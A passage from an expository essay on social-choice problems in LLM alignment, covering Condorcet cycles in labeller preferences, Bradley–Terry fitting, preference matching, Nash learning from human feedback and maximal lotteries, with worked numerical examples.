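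Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, a reward model can capture a group's preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. On their definition, a reward model captures the preferences if it gives the majority's choice in every pair the higher score. How much higher the score is doesn't matter, so the definition covers many models besides Bradley–Terry.

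As we have just seen, a cycle rules out such a model. Without a cycle, one response must beat all the others. Otherwise, we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it until we returned to one we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We can give the response that beats all the others the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

Checking for cycles of three is enough to tell whether there are any cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step shortens any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

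Liu and colleagues also study how likely cycles are, assuming that each labeller has a strict ranking of the responses. With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. With n responses and at least three labellers who rank them at random, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches 1 very quickly as responses are added.

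They prove a similar result for the Luce model, which allows some responses to be more popular than others. Each response has a weight, and a labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two positive limits that are fixed however many responses there are, so no response can be arbitrarily less popular than another.

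This second result is less damaging to reward models than it looks. In the Luce model, the chance that a random person prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of both weights, which is exactly what Bradley–Terry assumes. Unless some weights are equal, majorities in a very large population would always prefer the response with the higher weight, so they would form no cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from having few labellers. If one response has twice the weight of another, most of a group of three labellers will prefer the lower-weighted response 26% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time for a group of 101. The theorem is good evidence that a small panel's majorities will contain cycles, but it doesn't show that the wider public's will.

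Cycles do no harm if one response beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), but Liu and colleagues find that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labellers, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about a tenth as likely. With more labellers, the exponent of n approaches −1. These results assume that the weights stay within fixed limits, but many of the extra responses that a language model generates are paraphrases or clearly worse answers.

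### Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the cycle

The fitting procedure always returns scores, so developers do not stop when they meet a cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores in the running example are about 0.20 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.27 for C.

| Comparison | True share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.58 |
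| C over A | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The Bradley–Terry scores predict a clear majority for A over C, although the true majority prefers C. They underestimate the majority's share in all three pairs by about 0.17, because the procedure matches each response's total and treats the cyclic part of the data as error. A's true shares against B and C are 0.70 and 0.45, and the predicted shares are 0.53 and 0.62. Both sets of shares add up to 1.15, which is A's Borda total. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Bradley–Terry scores always follow the Borda order if every response can have its own score and there are enough comparisons.

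Real reward models have to score all responses with one set of parameters, so the Borda result can fail. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that some such models can score one response below another even when every labeller prefers it. They also note that many developers replace the shares for each pair with a majority verdict before fitting. The scores then rank responses by the number of pairwise contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the running example each response wins one contest, so all three tie.

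The outcome also depends on which pairs people compare. Suppose the data include only two of the three pairs:

| Missing pair | Order of the fitted scores |
|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

The model fits the remaining shares perfectly in each case, so the developer sees no sign of a cycle. Any of the three responses can come first. This matters in practice because people compare only a tiny fraction of the responses a language model could produce.

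Paraphrases cause a similar problem. If we add a copy of C that people like just as much, the best scores become about 0.10 for A, 0.31 for B and −0.20 for each version of C. B moves ahead of A because its win over C now counts twice. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to responses with many similar ones around them. This keeps near-copies from having much effect, but the developer has to choose a measure of similarity.

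### From scores to answers

The simplest way to use the scores is to always give the highest-scoring response, which here is A. The minority's views then have no effect, even without a cycle. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. A perfectly accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, so a language model that maximises the score always gives the first.

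Their alternative, preference matching, makes the probability of each response proportional to its exponentiated score:

π(y) = e^(r(y)) ÷ Σ e^(r(y′))

Here π(y) is the probability that the language model gives response y, and the sum runs over all responses. With two responses, this reproduces the shares of 51% and 49%. In the running example, the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

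To obtain these probabilities, Xiao and colleagues train the language model to maximise the average of r(y) − log π(y). The second term rewards the model for spreading probability over more responses. They prove that this term is essentially the only correction that works if the correction may depend only on a response's probability.

Standard RLHF instead penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the language model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model it started as. With a penalty of weight τ, the best policy is proportional to

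π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/τ)

where π_ref is the reference model. This reproduces preference matching only if τ is 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability, which no useful language model does.

When Xiao and colleagues first applied preference matching directly, it produced unnatural text. The small model OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF (lower values generally indicate more natural text). This was probably because almost all possible strings of words are meaningless, yet the reward model still scores them. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted matching to responses that resemble natural language. The divergence from the target probabilities was then 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16 under standard RLHF, and 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23.

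Both models are small and old. The target came from the reward model, not directly from people, so a language model could match its reward model perfectly and still misrepresent a group whose preferences form a cycle. Preference matching also differs from the credence-proportional rule, which would give the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the shares of people who rank each one first.

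### Nash learning from human feedback

A cycle causes no such difficulty for a model that looks at two responses together and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, trains a preference model of this kind and uses it as the payoff in a game between two language models. A policy is a language model's probabilities for its possible responses, and the aim is to find the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

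max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two responses pick each with equal probability. In the running example, the lottery gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40.

Nobody can list every possible response and solve the game directly, so developers approximate the solution by training a model against versions of itself. A simple update of this type is

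new π(y) ∝ π(y) × e^(η × P(y ≻ π))

where η controls the size of each step. A response gains probability if people prefer it to the current policy's responses more often than they prefer the alternatives.

Suppose the three responses start with a probability of one third each, and η is 1. Against a random draw from this policy, A wins with probability (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.45) ÷ 3 = 0.55, B with 0.52 and C with 0.43. After one step their probabilities are 0.350, 0.339 and 0.311. The first step follows the Borda order because the opponent is equally likely to give any response. As A becomes more common, C does better, because most people prefer C to A. When the probabilities are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, every response wins half the time and the update changes nothing. The policy tends to circle this point without settling there, but its average over many small steps approaches the maximal lottery.

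In practice, Nash learning also penalises both players for moving away from the reference model. Halpern and colleagues give the payoff as

P(π ≻ π′) − τ × KL(π, π_ref) + τ × KL(π′, π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, which is a compromise between the maximal lottery and the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60:

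| Weight of the penalty | RLHF: A, B, C | Nash learning: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27, 0.23, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.22, 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.33, 0.29, 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.13, 0.37 |

The two methods measure success on different scales, so comparing values within a column makes more sense than comparing them across a row. As the penalty weakens, RLHF settles on A and Nash learning approaches the maximal lottery. With a strong penalty, both methods stay close to the reference model, whose answer probabilities do not come from a vote. If a model still gives varied answers after training, the variety may therefore come from the reference model rather than from any attempt to represent disagreement.

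Liu and colleagues describe Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it gives more than one response whenever there is no Condorcet winner. It preserves them only in a limited sense, since the majority's choice still wins every time when only two responses are available.

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether a different payoff could do better. They replace each share t with a function Ψ(t) and work out which functions preserve which properties. The game selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists if and only if Ψ(t) is below Ψ(½) for every t below one half, and at least Ψ(½) for every t above it. This condition is weak, so errors in the estimated shares don't stop the game from selecting a Condorcet winner as long as the model gets every majority right.

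When no response is a Condorcet winner, we might want the policy to choose only from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it. For continuous payoffs, restricting the policy to the Smith set also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½). Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use can violate this condition, because their estimates for "A over B" and "B over A" need not add up to 1.

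The logarithm of the odds, log(t ÷ (1 − t)), satisfies both conditions. In the running example it gives probabilities of about 0.51 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.39 for C, which are close to the maximal lottery's.

Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff that is a smooth, learnable function of the pairwise shares can guarantee preference matching, meaning a unique equilibrium equal to the target probabilities, even if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For payoffs that always select a Condorcet winner, two responses are enough to show the conflict. If 51% of people prefer one response, such a payoff gives it a probability of 1, but preference matching requires 0.51. A developer who wants proportional answers therefore needs a different method, such as the entropy term that Xiao and colleagues use.

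### What comparisons cannot reveal

The credence-proportional rule needs to know how many people rank each response first. Ordinary comparison data often can't show this. Consider two groups:

| | Half the people | The other half | Share in every pair | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | 0.50 | A and C |
| Group 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | 0.50 | B and C |

The rule should never select B in the first group or A in the second. But both groups have the same pairwise shares, so no method that uses only those shares can implement the rule in both. The maximal lottery doesn't have this problem, because it can be computed from the shares alone.

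The comparisons still limit the share of people who can rank each response first. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to each other response, so the share who rank A first can't exceed A's smallest pairwise share. In the running example, these limits are 0.45 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.25 for C. They add up to exactly 1, as the first-choice shares must, so each share must equal its limit. In the two groups above, each limit is 0.50 and the limits add up to 1.50, so many different first-choice shares are possible.

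*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) builds a training method on the same general idea. The method infers from pairwise data which divisions of the population are possible, then aims for a policy as proportional to the population as the data allow. An adjustable setting moves the policy from proportionality towards the Condorcet winner. The method is a reasonable response to incomplete data, but it can't recover information missing from the comparisons.

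Developers could instead collect better data. In the example above, asking each person for two comparisons would be enough to tell the two groups apart, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first group but prefers C to B in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can identify the types of voter under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of a response. Other work gets similar results by asking people to choose the best of three. These questions cost little more to collect than ordinary comparisons, but they help only if the data record which answers came from the same person.

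Another approach is to train several reward models and give each a weight. No single reward model can represent the running example, but three can, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. A system that draws one of these models for each question according to these weights, and follows it, uses the credence-proportional rule. Halpern and colleagues describe a method for fitting a small set of reward models to the observed shares. However, different sets can fit the same shares equally well, as the two groups above show.

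*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models' own choices. It treats a model as a "parliament of thoughts", a weighted mixture of consistent rankings. It proposes that such mixtures explain intransitive choices better than noise does, which would make a language model's cycles similar to the manager's. The fitting method reliably recovered mixtures of up to four rankings but did worse with five.

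### Tests and worst-case guarantees

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared the two training methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They used a single prompt asking for a favourite colour, with red, green and blue as possible answers. For each test they generated 2,048 comparisons from an invented population.

| Invented population | Model trained by RLHF | Model trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
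| 2 prefer red to blue; 3 prefer blue to red | Blue | Blue |
| 2 rank red, green, blue; 3 rank blue, red, green | Red | Blue |
| One each: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; blue, red, green | One arbitrary colour | About 33% each |

In the second population, three out of five people rank blue first, but red wins under RLHF because its Borda total is 7 and blue's is 6. In the third population, preferences form a balanced cycle and all three colours have equal Borda totals, so small accidents of training determined which colour the RLHF model gave. It gave that colour every time.

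These tests confirm that the mathematics holds in a real language model, but they are very far from ordinary use. All the preferences were synthetic, the answers were single words, and the theory behind the comparison assumes a negligible penalty for departing from the reference model. A maximal lottery and the credence-proportional rule also give the same probabilities in the balanced cycle, as they do in Nissan-Rozen's simplest example, so that case can't show which rule the model follows. A population divided like the running example would have been a better test.

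Maura-Rivero and colleagues also present the second test as evidence that self-play is robust to irrelevant alternatives, because adding green didn't change its answer. But this robustness holds only while blue remains the Condorcet winner, as the earlier example from *Distortion in Online Voting* showed.

The lottery also depends on the mix of people. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses maximal lotteries to rank AI models, gives an example with two groups of users who speak different languages. One group has a Condorcet winner and the other has a cycle, and changing the mix of the groups can change the lottery even if no majority flips. In the running example, if 5 people in 100 move from the ranking A, B, C to the ranking C, A, B, all three majorities stay on the same side, but B's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.20. A developer who recruits slightly different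 labellers could therefore train a noticeably different model.

Nash learning also has theoretical support that doesn't depend on cycles. In a model by Halpern and colleagues, each person's reward from a response lies between 0 and 1, and people choose between responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A parameter η measures how closely their choices follow their rewards. The distortion of a method is the largest possible ratio of the best available average reward to the average reward the method provides.

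When η is large, always choosing the Borda winner has a worst-case distortion of at least about η. The maximal lottery's worst-case distortion is at most about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison per person can do better. At η = 20, ignoring terms that vanish as η grows, Nash learning could provide as little as a tenth of the best average reward, and RLHF without a penalty as little as a twentieth. With a penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to policies that stay equally close to the reference model.

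This result is better for the maximal lottery than the earlier one about distances, where the lottery did no better than random dictatorship. But it covers only the worst case, so we can infer little from it about typical prompts. It also assumes that the sum of people's rewards is the right measure of success, which someone with moral doubts may not accept.

### Whether users should get random answers

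If developers trained a model to follow either lottery, people who asked it the same contested question would get different answers. One argument for this is that a single model may answer a million people, whereas a manager fills one job. If the model always gave A in the running example, all million would get A even though most of the population prefers C to A. Under the credence-proportional rule, about 450,000 would get A, 300,000 B and 250,000 C, which is almost like Lloyd's division of money. Halpern and colleagues add that sampling from several reward models keeps answers varied over repeated use, which is especially valuable in creative work.

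Each user still sees only one answer, which doesn't show that others got a different one. Someone who asks twice under the maximal lottery gets two different answers with probability 0.58. She can also keep asking until she gets the answer she wanted, so the draw isn't binding. And if the system always gives its most probable response, as some do, everyone gets A.

Fairness is a weak reason for the lottery. A lottery may be fair to the people whose comparisons trained the model, but the user is usually not one of them, and she may have asked because she wants the best answer. Xiao and colleagues limit preference matching to prompts that have no single correct answer. Someone has to decide which prompts those are, and a moral question may have a correct answer even if people disagree about it.

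Xiao and colleagues motivate matching with the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The right choice may depend on whether customers are split 90/10 or 20/80. But a model that recommended dishes at random, in proportion to customers' preferences, would be little help to the chain, which needs the figures themselves. Random answers are similarly unhelpful on many contested questions, where a model can instead say that people disagree, give the main reasons on each side and, if it has reliable data, report how common each view is.

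An answer that explains the disagreement adds a fourth response, D, to the choice. If 60% of people preferred D to each of A, B and C, D would be the Condorcet winner, and Nash learning would choose it every time. D would also have the highest Borda total, so RLHF would choose it too. The credence-proportional rule would never choose D unless some people ranked it first. Whether people prefer such answers is an empirical question, and many users may find them evasive.

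Halpern and colleagues mention other ways to use several reward models, such as presenting their answers together, combining them into a consensus statement, or following the model that best fits the user's stated views. The last option avoids giving the user a random answer, but it can reinforce what she already believes.

Random answers make most sense when several answers are acceptable and variety is useful, as when someone asks for a drink recommendation or a story idea. They are harder to defend as moral advice, because the model can explain the disagreement instead. An AI system that has to act, for example by deciding which of three patients a nurse should see first, can't only explain the disagreement, so its developers have to decide whether to break the cycle with a score or a lottery.
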